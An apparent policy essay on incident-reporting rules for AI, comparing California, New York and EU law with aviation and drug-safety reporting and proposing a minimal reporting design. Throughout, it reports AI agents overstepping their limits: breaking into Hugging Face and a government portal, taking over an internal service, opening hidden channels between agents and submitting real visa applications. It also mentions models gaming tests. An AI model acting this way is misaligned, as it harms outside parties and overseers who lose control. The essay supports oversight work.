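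To count ordinary errors, someone has to look for them. Suppose a company picks 2,000 conversations about tax deadlines at random and pays experts to check the answers. If 40 are wrong, the error rate is about 2%, with a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. If the next model gets only 20 of another 2,000 wrong, the company can be fairly confident that the new model is better, since chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 1 time in 100. None of the AI rules described below requires a count like this. People tell chatbots a good deal about their taxes, so the company would also need their permission or a reliable way to remove their names.

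### Deciding what must be reported

American aircraft operators must notify the NTSB immediately of certain events, such as a fire in flight, a flight control failure or a pilot too ill to work, even if nobody is hurt. Drug companies have 15 days to tell the FDA about a serious reaction that isn't on the drug's label, and can report most others later in batches. Neither rule requires a company to estimate how close it came to a catastrophe.

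SB 53 mostly does the opposite. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
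- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois, SB 315, take effect at the start of 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that they use essentially the same definition as California but a shorter deadline. New York's legislators originally passed a broader definition. It would have included a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, if either gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

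The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office. These are incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act sets no deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

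The Hugging Face break-in is a good test of these rules, because hardly anyone disputes that it was worth learning from.

| Rule | Deadline | Did the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No, according to state officials |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | 72 hours | Probably not, because the definition is so similar |
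| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay", or five days under the voluntary code | OpenAI reported it, but whether it had to is disputed |
| US agencies' guidance | Voluntary | Yes |

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far less than $1 billion. California's clause on deception comes closest to applying, because the agents passed messages that OpenAI had not authorised. But the clause would have required a report only if the agents had also deceived the company in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

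It is less clear whether EU law required OpenAI to report the break-in. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it did, but that future incidents may fall outside the rule. Fischer and Presta cite the same article but write that the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably would not cover the attack. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

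The American agencies have the most useful definition, though it is in a document that nobody has to follow. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside is affected. Actions that a criminal tricks an agent into taking do not count, because the criminal gave the instruction. The Hugging Face break-in clearly qualifies as a control incident, and so, most likely, does the agents' takeover of an internal OpenAI service a week earlier. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

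The deadline also matters. OpenAI dealt with the takeover of its internal service between 4 and 6 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. A 72-hour deadline would have made a report of the takeover due on 9 July, two days before the break-in. A 15-day deadline, like California's, would have made it due on 21 July, the day OpenAI told the public about the break-in. An early report might not have prevented anything, but someone outside OpenAI could have asked why testing had resumed.

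A reporting deadline that starts at discovery doesn't make a company discover incidents sooner. Johnson (2026) reports in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* that OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government statistics portal in June. The company found out in August and told the government on 10 September, by writing to a general inbox. A 72-hour rule would have removed most of the delay between discovery and reporting, but none of the delay before discovery. It could also discourage a company from searching its old records, since finding an incident would start the deadline.

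None of these rules would require a report about the hypothetical tax adviser that caused 20,000 missed deadlines. California counts deaths, injuries and damage from a "single incident", whereas the OECD's definition of an AI incident includes a "series of events". For scattered errors, whether a rule covers a series of events matters more than how many hours a company has to report.

### The American process since October 2026

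The federal government began asking for reports after an AI model under test submitted visa applications on the State Department's website. Anthropic told the department on 8 October that the model had submitted 20 applications, one in May and 19 in August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that failed to load, it found the real one (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department did not process any of the applications.

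The next day the leaders of the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that all AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". They did not say what would happen to a company that failed to disclose, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and other problems. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The three agencies published their voluntary practices the day after the meeting.

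The government can put a lot of pressure on companies without a law, especially those that want its contracts. But a company's lawyers will ask exactly what it must report and what happens if it doesn't, and nobody has yet given them a clear answer.

The slow progress of an older law suggests that even a clear statute might not help soon, and frontier models could go through a dozen generations during a similar delay. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) first had to write the detailed rule, and it missed its legal deadline. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) gave September as the new target, but *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While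 CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule was still awaiting White House review in November.

### Protecting those who report

If a pilot accidentally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA may still find that the pilot broke the rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or incompetence, and it does not apply to pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. NASA sends the pilot proof of filing and removes names from the report before sharing it.

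AI companies have much less protection. California exempts their reports from public records requests and protects some employees who warn about catastrophic risks, but a company can still face a lawsuit over what it reports. Like McGregor, Hoefer worries that a candid report would help a plaintiff, and he adds that it could also help a regulator or prosecutor.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal from the policy institute IAPS, recommends a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for those who report their own failures promptly and candidly. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join a voluntary scheme and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. This would give them a reason to keep reporting after the first embarrassing incident.

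A safe harbour for companies needs more care than one for pilots. A pilot who takes a stupid risk may die in the crash, whereas an AI company can profit from a risk that other people bear. If filing a report protected the company from every claim, it would owe its victims nothing. American law has a better model. Courts may not use the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in a claim for damages, but victims can prove the same facts with other evidence. Under a similar rule for AI, Adam Raine's parents could still have used his conversations with ChatGPT in court, but not a report in which OpenAI explained its mistakes to an investigator.

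The exchange also works only if failing to report is risky. Pilots report to NASA partly because the FAA can take away their licences, but AI companies have much less to fear from the government. The main federal hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission, and Fischer and Presta write that it is hard to identify such a person when an AI system acts by itself. Legislators would therefore need to create a penalty for hiding an incident before they could offer much in return for reporting one.

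Individual employees need protection too. ASRS takes reports from the person who made or saw the mistake, not just from an airline's legal department. An OpenAI team noticed the agents' behaviour in May, and a confidential channel might have given someone on that team another way to report it.

### Investigating

The NTSB could demand records from the airline, the army and the FAA when it investigated the Potomac collision. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975 because investigators may need to blame the government, as they did in this case. Manufacturers and airlines lend the board their engineers, who know the aircraft best, but they are not allowed to send lawyers or insurers. American rules require the operator to preserve the wreckage and records until investigators take charge.

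AI has no equivalent. OpenAI allowed outsiders to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. But *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara, describes such investigations as limited and voluntary and argues that they left important questions unanswered. Johnson reports that companies control the scope and timing of access for groups like METR. In Europe, the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But the AI Office enforces the law, so companies have good reason to involve their lawyers in every answer they give it.

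Senator Ed Markey's bill of September 2026 is closer to the aviation model. It would create a five-member board, with no more than three members from one party, a technical staff and the power to summon witnesses. The board would look at near misses as well as attacks and would not assign legal fault. But it would review only attacks that affected federal systems or critical infrastructure, and it is unclear whether Hugging Face would count. In November, members of both parties proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

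The United States tried something similar with the Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022 on the NTSB's model. The board investigated several major hacks and published blunt findings about Microsoft's security, but it had no power to summon witnesses, and its members had other jobs. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed them all while they were investigating a Chinese attack on American phone companies. A board that an administration can close at will is not independent in the way the NTSB is, so Markey's fixed five-year terms matter at least as much as his subpoena power.

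Investigators would also need the evidence to be preserved. The SAFE proposal, a reporting framework for AI agents that more than 120 organisations support, lists nine kinds of evidence to keep, including prompts, tool calls and human approvals. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* makes the good objection that people may never recognise an incident if the evidence for it was not on the list. A rule like aviation's would have required OpenAI to copy its agents' messages before the July repair erased them.

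### Sharing the lessons

Through ASRS, NASA sends warnings to people who can fix a hazard, publishes a monthly bulletin of pilots' stories and puts the reports, with names removed, in a public database. TWA's pilots had no such system in 1974. But ASRS cannot order anyone to act, and the records of close passes near Washington's airport show that collecting records is useless if nobody analyses them.

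In 2026 AI companies learned of one another's failures mainly from announcements and the press. OpenAI's announcement quickly led Anthropic to search its own records. But when Google's Gemini broke into three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google said nothing publicly for nearly two months, until the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. According to GovAI, the EU's rules do not require developers to share lessons with one another. California will publish its summary once a year, and a company that replaces its model every four months will replace it three times in that period.

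Companies worry, with some reason, that publishing details will help attackers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the industry's safety body, stresses getting timely information to the right people. The Forum's members agreed in 2025 to share information about weaknesses and threats with each other. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a legally mandated system, modelled partly on those in nuclear power and aviation, that would help governments prepare countermeasures.

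Secrecy is often justified for a few weeks and for a small part of a report. Software developers needed time to repair PHP before anyone described the flaw, but they published the details afterwards. Every developer could benefit from knowing that OpenAI's agents had used a shared internal service to exchange messages, without seeing the code the agents used to break in. But removing too much would keep others from learning from the report, as it would with the proposed database of trading failures, which leaves out dates.

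### Checking that someone fixed the problem

The NTSB cannot order anyone to carry out its recommendations, but it keeps a public list of them and marks each reply as acceptable or not. The Transportation Department must reply within 90 days. By the NTSB's own count, recipients eventually adopt more than 80% of its recommendations, though sometimes only after decades. After two trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, the board began calling for equipment that would stop a train automatically. Congress required it on many railways in 2008, after another collision killed 25 people in California, and the railways finished installing it in December 2020.

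The three American agencies advise AI developers to verify and strengthen their barriers before restarting an agent. The White House task force expects companies to put safeguards in place, and the EU asks them to report possible corrective measures. None of these measures provides for routine outside checks that a repair worked. AECL said its modified Therac-25 machines were at least 100,000 times safer, but nobody independent tested that claim before another patient was burned.

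Developers will soon replace a repaired AI model, unlike a repaired railway, so investigators would also need to check whether later models have the same fault. They could turn each serious incident into a set of tests and run them on the repaired model and every later one. Suppose a model used to work around a restriction in one of every 100 impossible tasks, and the developer says it now does so in one of every 1,000. If that's true, investigators should see about three failures in 3,000 attempts, instead of 30. They would have to keep some of the tests secret, or the developer could train the model to pass them. Even then, a model that recognised the tests might behave well only during them.

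### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief addresses most of these gaps. The examples in the right-hand column apply its recommendations to the failures of 2026.

| GovAI recommends | What it might have changed |
|---|---|
| Requiring reports of near misses | OpenAI might have had to report its agents' behaviour before they reached Hugging Face |
| Including training, testing and internal use | The rules would have covered the break-ins, which happened in tests |
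| Independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI would not have decided how much outsiders could see |
| More reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator | Hugging Face might have learned sooner whose agents were on its servers |
| Specifying what data developers must keep | OpenAI would have had to save the agents' messages |
| Trying out safe harbours for early, candid reports | Companies would have had less reason to let lawyers choose the wording |
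| Plans to fix failures, follow-up checks and shared lessons | Someone outside OpenAI could have checked the July repair |

Reporting near misses would probably have made the biggest difference. OpenAI traced the behaviour behind the break-in to May, so there were about six weeks in which a report could have helped. Better tracing of agents might also have helped Philadelphia police recognise the false murder tip.

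But GovAI's recommendations are designed for dramatic failures of frontier models. They would do little about everyday wrong answers, because a company can report only the ones it has recognised. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, recommend combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports, which would catch more of these errors. In June 2026 a member of the House introduced a bill to make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities even before they cause an incident, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

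### Too many reports, small firms and open models

Companies and governments could probably handle the volume of reports, even if many were trivial. Suppose that 800 million people use a chatbot each week and one in 100,000 of them reports a problem. The company would receive 8,000 reports a week. If each takes 15 minutes to read, it would need about 50 full-time readers, which a company of that size can easily afford. ASRS already handles about 2,000 reports a week.

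The harder problem is noticing that ten of the 8,000 describe the same new flaw. Like drug companies, AI companies could periodically send counts of familiar failures and quickly report any serious new kind. They would still make mistakes, as OpenAI's staff did with the alert of 27 June. But an outside body could check their decisions if it received both the counts and some of the original records.

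The present laws cover only models whose training costs tens of millions of dollars or more, so cost is a weak objection to them. Cost would be a stronger objection if legislators extended the laws to every firm that builds on someone else's model. A clinic with 20 employees cannot reconstruct what a chatbot did or keep years of logs, but it could fill in a one-page form and the developer could do the technical work. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, recommend making reports cheaper, partly because they think the RAISE Act gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting.

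The most serious objection concerns open models, because a developer cannot see what goes wrong when people run a downloaded model on their own computers. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads from device to device, and a criminal who released such a worm would not report it. Matias and Zhang also argue that a threshold based on computing power misses the danger from agents, which depends more on how independently they work and what tools they can use.

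One recommendation is to collect reports along the whole supply chain, because the hosting company, the maker of the agent's software and the victim may each see part of what happened. These reports would reveal some attacks, but only through their effects on victims. Investigators might learn that an AI agent had entered a hospital's network without ever learning which model it used. Even if they identified the model, they could not recall the copies of it.

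### A minimal design

A workable system could start smaller than most of the proposals. Large developers would report any event on a short list within 72 hours, including events in tests and internal use, whether or not anyone was hurt. The list would include an agent entering someone else's computer, switching off its monitoring or opening a hidden channel to other agents. Engineers can recognise these events, like a fire in flight, without deciding how much worse they could have been. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) identifies evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibility as work still to do, so the first version of the list would need correcting.

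Everyone else, including users, employees, small firms and victims, could report voluntarily and confidentially to a body with no power to punish them. That body would pass the reports on without names. The law would keep candid reports out of lawsuits, but victims could still prove their case in other ways. It would also punish companies that hid an event on the mandatory list.

A small independent board would investigate the most serious incidents and a few near misses. It would choose the near misses at random because people tend to pick the ones that already alarm them, and nobody found the O-ring damage or the close passes alarming enough. The board would publish its recommendations and the developers' replies, and rerun its tests on each new model. Large developers would have experts check random samples of ordinary conversations for the scattered errors that nobody reports, and would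 publish the error rates.

Such a system would partly meet three of the five conditions for learning from failure. More people would notice failures, but they would still miss many harms that look like ordinary bad luck unless researchers could also compare users with non-users. Preserved records would make failures much easier to trace to their causes when a developer runs the model, but not when someone else runs a downloaded copy. If engineers knew how to correct a failure, deadlines and repeated tests would make the correction more likely to reach the next model in time.

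A reporting system cannot ensure that people will survive a failure or be able to undo it. That depends on what the AI can do and on the barriers people put around it beforehand. A reporting system also cannot ensure that small failures resemble the large ones people fear. If a dangerous model behaves perfectly until it has the power to do serious harm, the board will have nothing to investigate until then.
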